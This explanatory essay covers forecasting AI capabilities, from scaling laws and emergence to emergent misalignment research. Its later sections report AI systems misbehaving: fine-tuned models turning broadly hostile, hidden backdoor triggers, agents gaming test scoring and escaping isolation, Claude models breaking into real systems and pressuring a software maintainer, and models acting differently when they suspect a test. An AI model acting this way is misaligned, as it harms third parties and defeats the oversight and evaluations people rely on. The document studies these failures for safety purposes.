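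The last example suggests that some of the 28 failures result from how the experiments were done rather than from the skills themselves. The 39% figure also describes only one set of models and tests, so it is not an estimate for all the abilities an AI might have. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make more skills predictable.

Some of the same researchers then tried a method that assumes no formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast how other networks' scores would develop. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to one billion weights. For each new run, it received the scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 tokens.

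Across 66 tests, the network's forecasts for the rest of the run were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though Hu and colleagues had given the curve the true future loss. The network also did well on models with up to 12 billion weights and on a model with an unfamiliar design. Its uncertainty ranges were fairly accurate, with 77.6% of the true scores falling within ranges meant to contain 80%.

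The method predicted scores on some tests much better than on others. On HellaSwag its average error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for always predicting the average score of past models. On the yes-or-no questions, its error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the same baseline. A developer also has to complete a fifth of a training run before the method can give a forecast.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size, settings and architecture. Once one model has shown a skill at a certain loss, developers can expect it in the next model that reaches that loss. But they can't use this to predict what the first model to reach a lower loss than any before it will be able to do.

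### The same model trained ten times

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a skill also depends on the seed, even knowing everything about a model's size, data and settings will not be enough to predict it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether skills depend on the seed in Pythia, a family of public language models whose makers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each.

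In one task, the model sees a sequence that runs from 1 to 9 and then starts again, and has to continue it after the second 8. All ten models with 160 million weights learned to answer "9", as did all ten with 410 million. At smaller sizes, some models learned this and others never did, depending on the seed. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between runs of the same size.

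Baherwani and colleagues still found a jump when they used a smoother measure, the probability that a model gave to the right token. This probability could have risen gradually, but in the run they plotted, it stayed very small and then rose abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next.

The researchers traced the change to the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, they concentrated on particular tokens, such as the immediately preceding token or the token to be copied. When the researchers inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from after the jump into the copy of the model saved before the jump, they recovered most of the missing ability.

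A simpler puzzle shows why such learning can be sudden. A small network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit was 1 if three particular input bits contained an odd number of 1s, and the network had to learn which three. There are 560 possible groups of three, and knowing only two of the right bits is no better than guessing, so there is little partial progress to reward. The network learned the output bits at different times, in sharp jumps, and in a different order for each random seed. When Baherwani and colleagues steered its attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

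Researchers can still predict how often a skill will appear. If three out of ten small models learn a task, researchers can expect about 30% of similar models to learn it, and a higher share of larger models. An average score of 30% would be misleading, because each model either learns the task or doesn't. A company that trains a very expensive model only once can't tell from these rates whether that model will learn the task.

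The Pythia experiments used short tasks, each tested on a single prompt, and models that were tiny by today's standards. Since larger models learned the skills more reliably, the seed may matter little for skills that a big model can easily learn. It could still matter for skills that such a model can barely learn, but the experiments did not test this.

### Forecasting a skill from its precursor

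Even when an ability emerges at a random time, there may be warning signs during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to forecast when a model would develop induction, the skill of completing "Harry" with "Potter" after seeing the full name. The first part of the mechanism behind this skill, an attention head that attends to the previous token, usually forms before the skill appears.

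Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecasting rule raised an alarm when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. The median alarm came 975 steps before induction, which was about 15% of the training steps up to induction. Models with earlier alarms almost always developed induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

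A rule based on the loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. By then the models were already acquiring the skill, so the rule was detecting it more than forecasting it.

Howe used half of the models to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, which contained the right moment for all 15 of the others. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new models, where it was right for all ten wider models and nine of the ten trained on a different language. The gain in precision was modest in absolute terms, because someone who ignored the alarm and guessed the middle of the range for all 30 original models would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps.

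A good alarm must also not go off when the skill will not develop. Howe trained 15 models that could not develop induction, either because their language contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None caused a false alarm. But in these languages the previous-token head was useless without repetition, so nothing in training favored its formation.

Howe therefore built a language to make the rule fail. In this language, the previous token helped predict the next one even without repeated passages, so the first part of the mechanism was useful on its own. Howe used the language to train ten models that could not develop induction, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten.

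The repaired rule required both the previous-token head and an early improvement in the model's ability to copy to be present at the same check. Howe wrote the rule down before the test. It gave no false alarms for the ten blocked models. For ten others that developed induction, it predicted the order perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. To find such a repair, a researcher has to understand the mechanism well enough to know what else must be present.

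The fixed delay of about 975 steps failed as well. When Howe halved the size of the training steps, the delay more than doubled. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at about the same fraction of the way to induction, typically 84%, which means

time of induction ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

If the alarm comes at step 10,000, this rule predicts that induction will appear at about step 11,900, and Howe's interval runs from 11,100 to 13,600. In a final test at a new step size, the interval contained the step at which induction appeared for all five models.

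These forecasts concern one skill with a well-understood mechanism, in small models trained on artificial languages. Howe also found that the precursor appeared before the skill in three families of public models, but each configuration had only one run, so Howe could not test whether the method predicts differences between seeds. Nobody knows a precursor for most of the abilities that worry AI companies. A company also cannot train dozens of copies of its largest model, including some that lack the ability, to measure the rate of false alarms.

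In related experiments, one internal signal initially looked like the best forecast of all. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before a skill appeared, but it failed when Howe tested it on fresh runs. The signal had mostly reflected a change the experimenters had made to the training, not the approach of a skill.

### When algorithms drive the gains

Howe's fixed delay was accurate until the training procedure changed. Forecasts for the largest models have a similar weakness, because companies keep changing their procedures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan still considers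 computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the effect of better algorithms with a curve that relates a model's abilities to the computing power used to train it. A better algorithm shifts the curve, so developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. Forecasters have to predict how much computing power companies will use and also how far the curve will move.

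Progress in algorithms is harder to predict than growth in computing power. Companies order chips and build data centres years ahead, so outsiders can estimate the computing power they will have. Future algorithms are future knowledge, which Popper thought nobody could predict by scientific means. A forecaster can extend the past rate of improvement, but small disagreements about that rate compound. If one forecaster expects algorithms to become three times as efficient each year and another expects six times, their estimates will differ by a factor of 4 after two years and 16 after four, even if they agree about the chips.

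Researchers may also misjudge a new algorithm if they rely on small experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes innovations that help little in small models and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Researchers who tested it only at the smaller scale might discard it.

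They can sometimes avoid this mistake by comparing small models of several sizes. Lourie and colleagues did so for normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Developers had taken years to settle where to put these layers. Using well-tuned small models, the researchers found that putting the layers before the main operations, instead of after, worked better as models grew.

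Even a long, steady trend over time can break. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later models. The break is consistent with the scaling formula, which relates loss to model size and data for a given method, not to time.

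The loss also doesn't cover everything that makes a model capable. After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that such methods mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

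Language models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

The effect is also visible across the industry. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of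 acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models.

Loss could become a worse predictor of ability if it were used to regulate companies. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on levels of loss they would not go below until they could understand and monitor their models better. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. The policy would then change the past relationship between loss and ability, as Lucas warned policies could do to relationships in economics.

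### Whether a jump is emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object to calling any of these sudden gains emergent based on test scores alone. In their view, emergence requires a new, shorter description of a system that still predicts its behaviour, but it does not require an abrupt change. For example, physicists describe water using a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, instead of following every molecule.

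A sudden jump in a score is not enough to show that a model has reorganised itself internally. In the ten-token example, the share of correct answers rises sharply even though the model improves steadily at each token, and this rise doesn't require a new internal organisation. A network might also reorganise itself in a way that improves its scores only gradually.

Krakauer and colleagues would look for evidence inside the network, such as a more compact way to represent information or a new set of basic elements that it can use for many tasks. They reject one popular candidate, double descent, because ordinary curve-fitting can produce it too. In double descent, a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. They are more persuaded by research on an image network in which the statistical pattern of the weights changed in kind just where the errors peaked.

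They add that claims of emergence need more careful evidence in learning systems than in gases or crystals. In a gas, order comes from many nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. But training adjusts each weight of a language model individually, and much of the resulting structure comes from the training text. A claim of emergence should therefore identify both the small-scale mechanism and the large-scale property it produces.

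By this standard, the attention patterns in the Pythia models are better evidence than a rising score, because Baherwani and colleagues identified an internal change and showed that it produced the skill. But a pattern spread over 16 heads in one small model is still far from a short theory of how that model will behave.

Under this definition from Krakauer and colleagues, emergence gives people a shortcut to prediction, whereas Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if people can derive it only by simulation. Both ideas can apply to the same system, because people may have to watch it run before they find the shorter description. For example, researchers discovered how induction works by studying models that had already learned it, and only then could Howe use the mechanism to forecast when new models would learn it.

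## Unforeseen behaviour of AI models in experiments and in use

Howe could forecast when a small model would learn induction because researchers already knew what induction was and how it worked. Forecasting is harder when the forecaster doesn't know what to look for. In late 2024, researchers found by accident that training a model to do one harmful thing could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have since watched groups of models form conventions that nobody gave them, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests.

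### The discovery of emergent misalignment

Owain Evans, who supervised the research, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that it grew out of a study of whether models can describe their own habits. His team had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and found that the model could report doing so. They also asked it to rate how well aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself a low score. His colleague Jan Betley wondered whether the score was accurate and asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis.

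*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a model was fine-tuned on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each with a reply that contained a security flaw and no warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply copies it but also lets everyone who uses the computer alter the copy. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored, and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

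To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times and had another copy of GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. They discarded incoherent answers and counted a score below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Because the researchers had selected those eight questions, they also tested a longer list fixed in advance, and the rate fell to 6%. On the selected questions, the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 showed almost no effect.

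The team then varied the training data to find out what caused the change:

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Often misaligned |
| Secure code | Little or no misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a security class | No similar misalignment |
| Replies that comply with harmful requests | Little misalignment, though the model now complies with many harmful requests |
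| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Misaligned only when the trigger appears |

The third row is the most informative because it uses the same code as the first and differs only in whether the reply looks like a betrayal of the user. The last row matters for testing because a developer who did not know the trigger could examine such a model and find nothing wrong.

The effect also occurs without training on code. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 lists of numbers, to which it often added numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the lists. That copy also gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions phrased like the training data. Copies trained on numbers from a model without the instruction rarely or never gave such answers.

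### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues surveyed AI researchers who did not know the results, according to the blog essay *On Emergent Misalignment*. They mixed the real findings into a long list of other plausible ones and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real findings as highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humanity.

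This design guards against hindsight bias because the respondents could not tell which findings were real. But they rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, so nobody can score them as Tetlock scored his experts. Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey" and that he knew of no earlier theory that implied the result. The survey is good evidence that the finding surprised the people he asked, but weaker evidence about AI researchers in general.

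After the result became public, many people said they had expected it. The commentator Colin Fraser said he had predicted it and was still surprised. He had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. That was correct, but it would have been equally correct if the model had become rude or started answering in French.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a single pattern in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. A referee for *Nature* therefore objected, in the journal's *Peer Review File*, that nobody should be surprised if narrow training undoes a model's safety training everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusing a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to a harmless one. Their experiments support this distinction. The model trained to comply with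 harmful requests stopped refusing but rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and the model trained on insecure code did roughly the reverse.

People did better at predicting further features of the effect once they knew it existed. Fraser suggested that training on insecure code had reversed GPT-4o's safety training, and proposed repeating the experiment on a model without such training. *On Emergent Misalignment* includes a discussion of this idea with the AI model Claude 3.7, which gave an 85% chance that the effect would still appear. Betley and colleagues later found the effect in a fine-tuned model that had previously learned only to predict text, so safety training cannot be the whole cause. However, they had to place their questions inside a programming task because this model answered everything with code. Another commentator, known as Janus, expected stronger models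 to show a stronger effect, and GPT-4.1 later did. These two successes come from a long discussion, so they show only that correct forecasts were possible.

### How large the effect is

The same referee pointed out that on the questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues answered with later results. These include rates that James Chua and colleagues measured in 2025 after training two models on subtly harmful advice:

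| Subject of the advice | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% | 48% |
| Law | 5% | 40% |
| Security | 14% | 51% |

A reader who commented on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post about making the effect easier to study, was unconvinced by the original experiment with code. The reader noted that the public model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct showed the effect at a rate of only 4–6% in two separate attempts, and added that the most striking rates came from questions that the researchers had picked, or had formatted to resemble the training data.

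Rates this low are hard to interpret. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers with several AI judges and cut-off points, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A rate of 5% in a small model may therefore mean only that unusual training has disturbed it.

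That cannot explain a rate of 50%, or the results of more recent experiments with bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% after training on bad medical or sports advice and 35% after training on bad financial advice, on 168 questions outside the subject of the training. The effect is real, but its size depends on the model, the data, the questions and the judge. Even a forecaster who had foreseen the effect would have had great trouble predicting its rate.

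The rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour occur. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same requests with good replies and found almost no misalignment, so the bad replies were responsible.

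The *Nature* referee also objected to the word "emergent" and suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers defend "emergent" by analogy with emergent abilities, since the effect is strong in large models and slight or absent in small ones. By the stricter standard of Krakauer and colleagues, the researchers would need to show that the model's internal organisation changed as well as its answers.

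### Why the training spreads

In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some evidence of that kind. Certain internal features grow stronger during such training, including one they named "toxic persona". This feature is most active on text by or about unpleasant characters, and strengthening or weakening it changes how often the model misbehaves. Evans offers a similar explanation. A well-behaved model gives malicious code a low probability, and training can raise that probability by making the character the model plays more malicious in general. This also affects the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as those about dinner parties.

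Training could instead have taught the model to be malicious only when writing code. In 2026 Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two outcomes and found that it is easier for a model to learn to be malicious in general. This outcome is more efficient, because a smaller change to the weights produces the required behaviour, and more stable, because small disturbances to the weights disrupt it less.

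A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how efficiency can lead to this result. Suppose *g* makes a model's advice worse on every subject and *m* makes only its medical advice worse. Because the model already has a strong general notion of bad advice, *g* has three times as much effect as *m*:

- badness of medical advice = 3g + m
- badness of other advice = 3g

Both numbers start at 0. Training continues until the badness of medical advice reaches 1, and it does not constrain advice on other subjects. The purely narrow solution is *g* = 0 and *m* = 1. But training shifts each number in proportion to its effect, so *g* moves three times as far as *m*, and they stop at *g* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.1. Medical advice then has a badness of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and all other advice has a badness of 0.9. The sum of the squared changes is 0.1, compared with 1 for the narrow solution.

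A real network has billions of weights, and nobody knew in advance that "malicious" would work like *g*. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and varied the size of the training steps over time. They hoped that some schedule would avoid the general solution and teach the advice without making the model behave worse elsewhere, but none made a meaningful difference. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the narrow material, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

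Researchers still dispute the explanation. Domingues and colleagues list three rival accounts, based on a malicious persona, the intent implied by the data, and the training process itself. They note that researchers have tested each account on a different combination of models and data, which makes the accounts hard to compare. The accounts may be compatible, since a persona could make the general solution efficient.

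Researchers have found ways to reduce the effect, although there is no settled explanation for it. When Wang and colleagues mixed good examples with the bad ones, insecure code caused broad misalignment only if at least 75% of the examples were bad, but for bad medical advice 25% was enough. Further training on a small number of good examples, even on another subject, reversed much of the misalignment.

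### Forecasting misalignment before training

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state before fine-tuning helps predict its later behaviour. They recorded the original model's activations on each test question and used them to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to that question would be. Their formula's predictions had an R² between 0.2 and 0.5.

This is a partial success. Some questions are more likely than others to draw out bad behaviour, and there are some signs beforehand of which ones. But Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to scores from the fine-tuned model before testing it on questions they had left out, so someone with only the original model could not have built it. The formula also predicts only which questions will draw out bad behaviour, not whether a given dataset will cause misalignment.

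In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set forecasters the harder task of estimating the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. They collected results for 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecasting system had not seen, to imitate the position of a developer who has studied only weaker models.

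The main measure of forecasters' accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher figure to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading AI models, given a description of the case and 100 training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast how training would affect them scored 0.45.

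Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem. An AI system reads samples of the dataset and rates how consistently the data push towards the specific misbehaviour and how strongly they push towards any misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the misbehaviour was in earlier experiments and how often the model already shows it. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases, and always predicting 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17, so the improvement is moderate. When the researchers asked the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the probabilities from the same four numbers, it ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were poor, with a Brier score of 0.206.

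The system measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and Chen and colleagues say that its value for open-ended conversations is unclear. It also needs somebody to name the misbehaviour beforehand, and in 2024 nobody had asked the relevant question. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rating for misbehaviour of any kind might one day warn of failures that nobody has listed, but they have not yet tested this.

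### Conventions in groups of models

Some behaviour, unlike emergent misalignment, arises only when models interact, and tests of each model alone can miss it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language models play a naming game. In each round, a program paired models at random and asked both to choose a name, such as a letter, from the same list. Both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they did not. Each model could see only its own last few rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

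The groups nonetheless settled on a single name. Researchers had good reason to expect this, because earlier simulations of the game and experiments with human players had produced the same pattern. It was less obvious that groups would reach some names much more often than others, even when individual models had no preference among the names at the start. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

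Such a bias can arise from the way models respond to a failed match. Suppose that models with no memory of earlier rounds choose A or B with equal probability. After a failed match, a model that chose A switches to B 30% of the time, while a model that chose B switches to A 50% of the time. Each failed pair has one model of each kind, so in the next round the first chooses A 70% of the time and the second 50%, an average of 60%. A test of the models' opening choices would show no preference, but a preference for A grows as the game goes on.

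A developer could have discovered this without running a group, by testing how a single model reacts to a failed match, but she would first have had to realise that this reaction matters. Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, which always chose a different name, could overturn an established convention once it was large enough. The size needed varied between models, so it was easier to foresee that there could be a tipping point than where it would be.

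### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

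Researchers already knew about this general kind of behaviour. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had warned about reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Vinge had argued in 1993 that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined for long. OpenAI's precautions also reflect such concerns, since there is little reason to isolate agents unless contact between them might cause trouble. None of these warnings included a prediction that the trouble would come in the summer of 2026, that the agents would use a message board, or that hundreds of them would attack a particular company.

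Such warnings are pattern predictions of a low degree, in Scheall's sense. A warning that systems will sometimes exploit their scoring, with no date or rate attached, rules out very little, and whoever made it deserves only modest credit when it comes true. It can still be useful because it gives developers reason to record what agents do and to limit the agents' access, and neither precaution requires knowing what form the trouble will take.

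Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' behaviour was misaligned because they recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

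Anthropic was running these tests because it expected that its models might be able to break into computers. It had not foreseen that an ordinary human error would combine with a model that explained away the signs of that error. Someone who studied only the model, or only the network, would have had only part of the information needed to predict this.

A separate incident suggests that the models might not have stopped even if they had known the instruction was false. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a task with internet access and some safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute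 later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Anyone who used those answers to predict what the model would do would have been wrong.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers rely on tests to predict how a model will behave in use, which works only if the model behaves the same way in both. Many models now write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

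Let *s* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test. Let *q* be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *p* its rate in the others. The test then measures

measured rate = s × q + (1 − s) × p

If a model detects signs of a test in 96% of test cases (*s* = 0.96), and misbehaves in none of those but in 10% of the rest, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.04 × 10%, or 0.4%. A developer who relied on this figure would expect one failure in 250 uses, but the true rate would be one in ten among users who give no hint of a test.

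More testing helps less when a model often suspects that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, a statistician can normally be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and its behaviour in them is no guide to its behaviour in the rest, only 40 runs count. The statistician can then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. If the model kept suspecting a test equally often, the developer would need 25,000 runs to get back to 0.3%.

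These figures describe a bad case, since *q* and *p* may be equal. A model can mention that it might be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise, in which case the test is just as informative. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often once researchers had suppressed its recognition of tests, which suggests that this recognition can change a model's behaviour, though the result comes from one model and one set of tests. The institute's 96% covers only the suspicions that its researchers could detect.

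A test result is a forecast of how a model will behave, and a model that detects the test can make that forecast wrong by behaving differently, much as people can when they react to a published prediction. The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this has a drawback. As models get better at detecting artificial details, developers have to test them in conditions closer to the real world, including real software and sometimes a real internet connection. The incidents of 2026 happened in tests of roughly this kind.

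Models can also mistake real use for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were acting on real systems but treated them as a simulation. A model that has met thousands of tests may come to regard almost everything as one. If it takes fewer precautions when it believes nothing is at stake, this suspicion makes it more dangerous in use. A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being observed only looks safer than it is. Developers who know that a model often suspects tests therefore need further experiments to tell whether the test results overstate or understate its safety.

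### A known failure becomes rarer

Once developers know of a kind of failure, they can measure it in each new model. Anthropic does this with a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer, which it deliberately weakens so that a model could get out. It then counts how often the model uses passwords or files from outside. Help Net Security gives the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026):

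| Model | Scenarios with unsanctioned access |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws in software, yet its rate of unsanctioned access is less than a twelfth as high. Even this lower rate matters for a company that runs many agents. If each of 50 independent runs under these conditions has a 3.1% chance of unsanctioned access, the probability of at least one case is 1 − 0.969<sup>50</sup>, or about 79%, but the company would not know in advance which agent would do it.

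The rate may have fallen partly because the model is better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. When the UK institute replayed its own incident, newer Claude models likewise attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Researchers could check this explanation by repeating the sandbox tests while weakening the internal activity that accompanies such suspicions, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. If the rate stayed near 3%, the improvement would probably carry over to real use.

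## What financial markets show

AI developers who discover a kind of failure can keep measuring it in later models. Patterns in market prices tend to be less durable, because people who find one can make money from it, and their trading gradually removes it. Traders who are good at predicting prices can therefore make a market hard to predict.

### A price rise that everyone foresees

Suppose a share costs $100 on Monday morning, and everyone then learns that a company will certainly pay $110 for it on Friday. Anyone who buys it for less than $110 makes a sure profit, ignoring interest, so buyers bid the price up to $110 at once. The price does not move on Friday because the expected rise already happened on Monday.

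Now suppose the purchase has only a 60% chance of going through, and the share will be worth $100 if it doesn't. If traders want no reward for taking a risk, the price on Monday will be 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 100, or $106. On Friday the share will either gain $4 or lose $6, so the expected change is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6, which is zero.

The economist Paul Samuelson proved the general result in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. Let X be what a contract will pay on some later date, and let I<sub>t</sub> be everything traders know on day t. If the price P<sub>t</sub> is always their best estimate of X, then

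E[P<sub>t+1</sub> | I<sub>t</sub>] = E[X | I<sub>t</sub>] = P<sub>t</sub>

where E[… | I<sub>t</sub>] means the average over all possibilities, given what traders know on day t. In words, the best estimate today of tomorrow's price is today's price. Traders who expected to raise their estimate tomorrow would already have a reason to raise it today.

Real prices follow this rule only roughly. *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* (Sims, 1980) points out that prices in a competitive market need not follow it. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* (Miller, 1979) sets out the usual version of the argument before challenging it, and that version allows for a steady upward drift that rewards investors for risk. Samuelson also showed only that price changes are uncorrelated with earlier changes, not that they are independent of earlier changes, so someone who cannot predict whether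 a price will rise or fall may still be able to predict whether it will move a lot.

Samuelson's traders get their information for free. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz asked what happens when traders have to pay for it. If prices reflected all available information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do any. But then prices would reflect no research, and the first person to do some would profit. The market can reach equilibrium only if prices reveal only part of what the researchers know.

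In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz worked out in full, some traders pay an amount *c* for research and the rest look only at the price. When neither group has a reason to switch,

uncertainty left to those who see only the price ÷ uncertainty left to those who paid = e<sup>2ac</sup>

where *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and uncertainty means the variance of the asset's return. If *ac* is 0.1, the traders who didn't pay are left with about 22% more uncertainty. Surprisingly, random buying and selling does not appear in the formula. More of it makes prices harder to read, which makes research more profitable, and just enough extra traders take it up to cancel the effect. Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove that this holds in general. Their argument still suggests that price changes are slightly predictable, mainly for people who pay to predict them.

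### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

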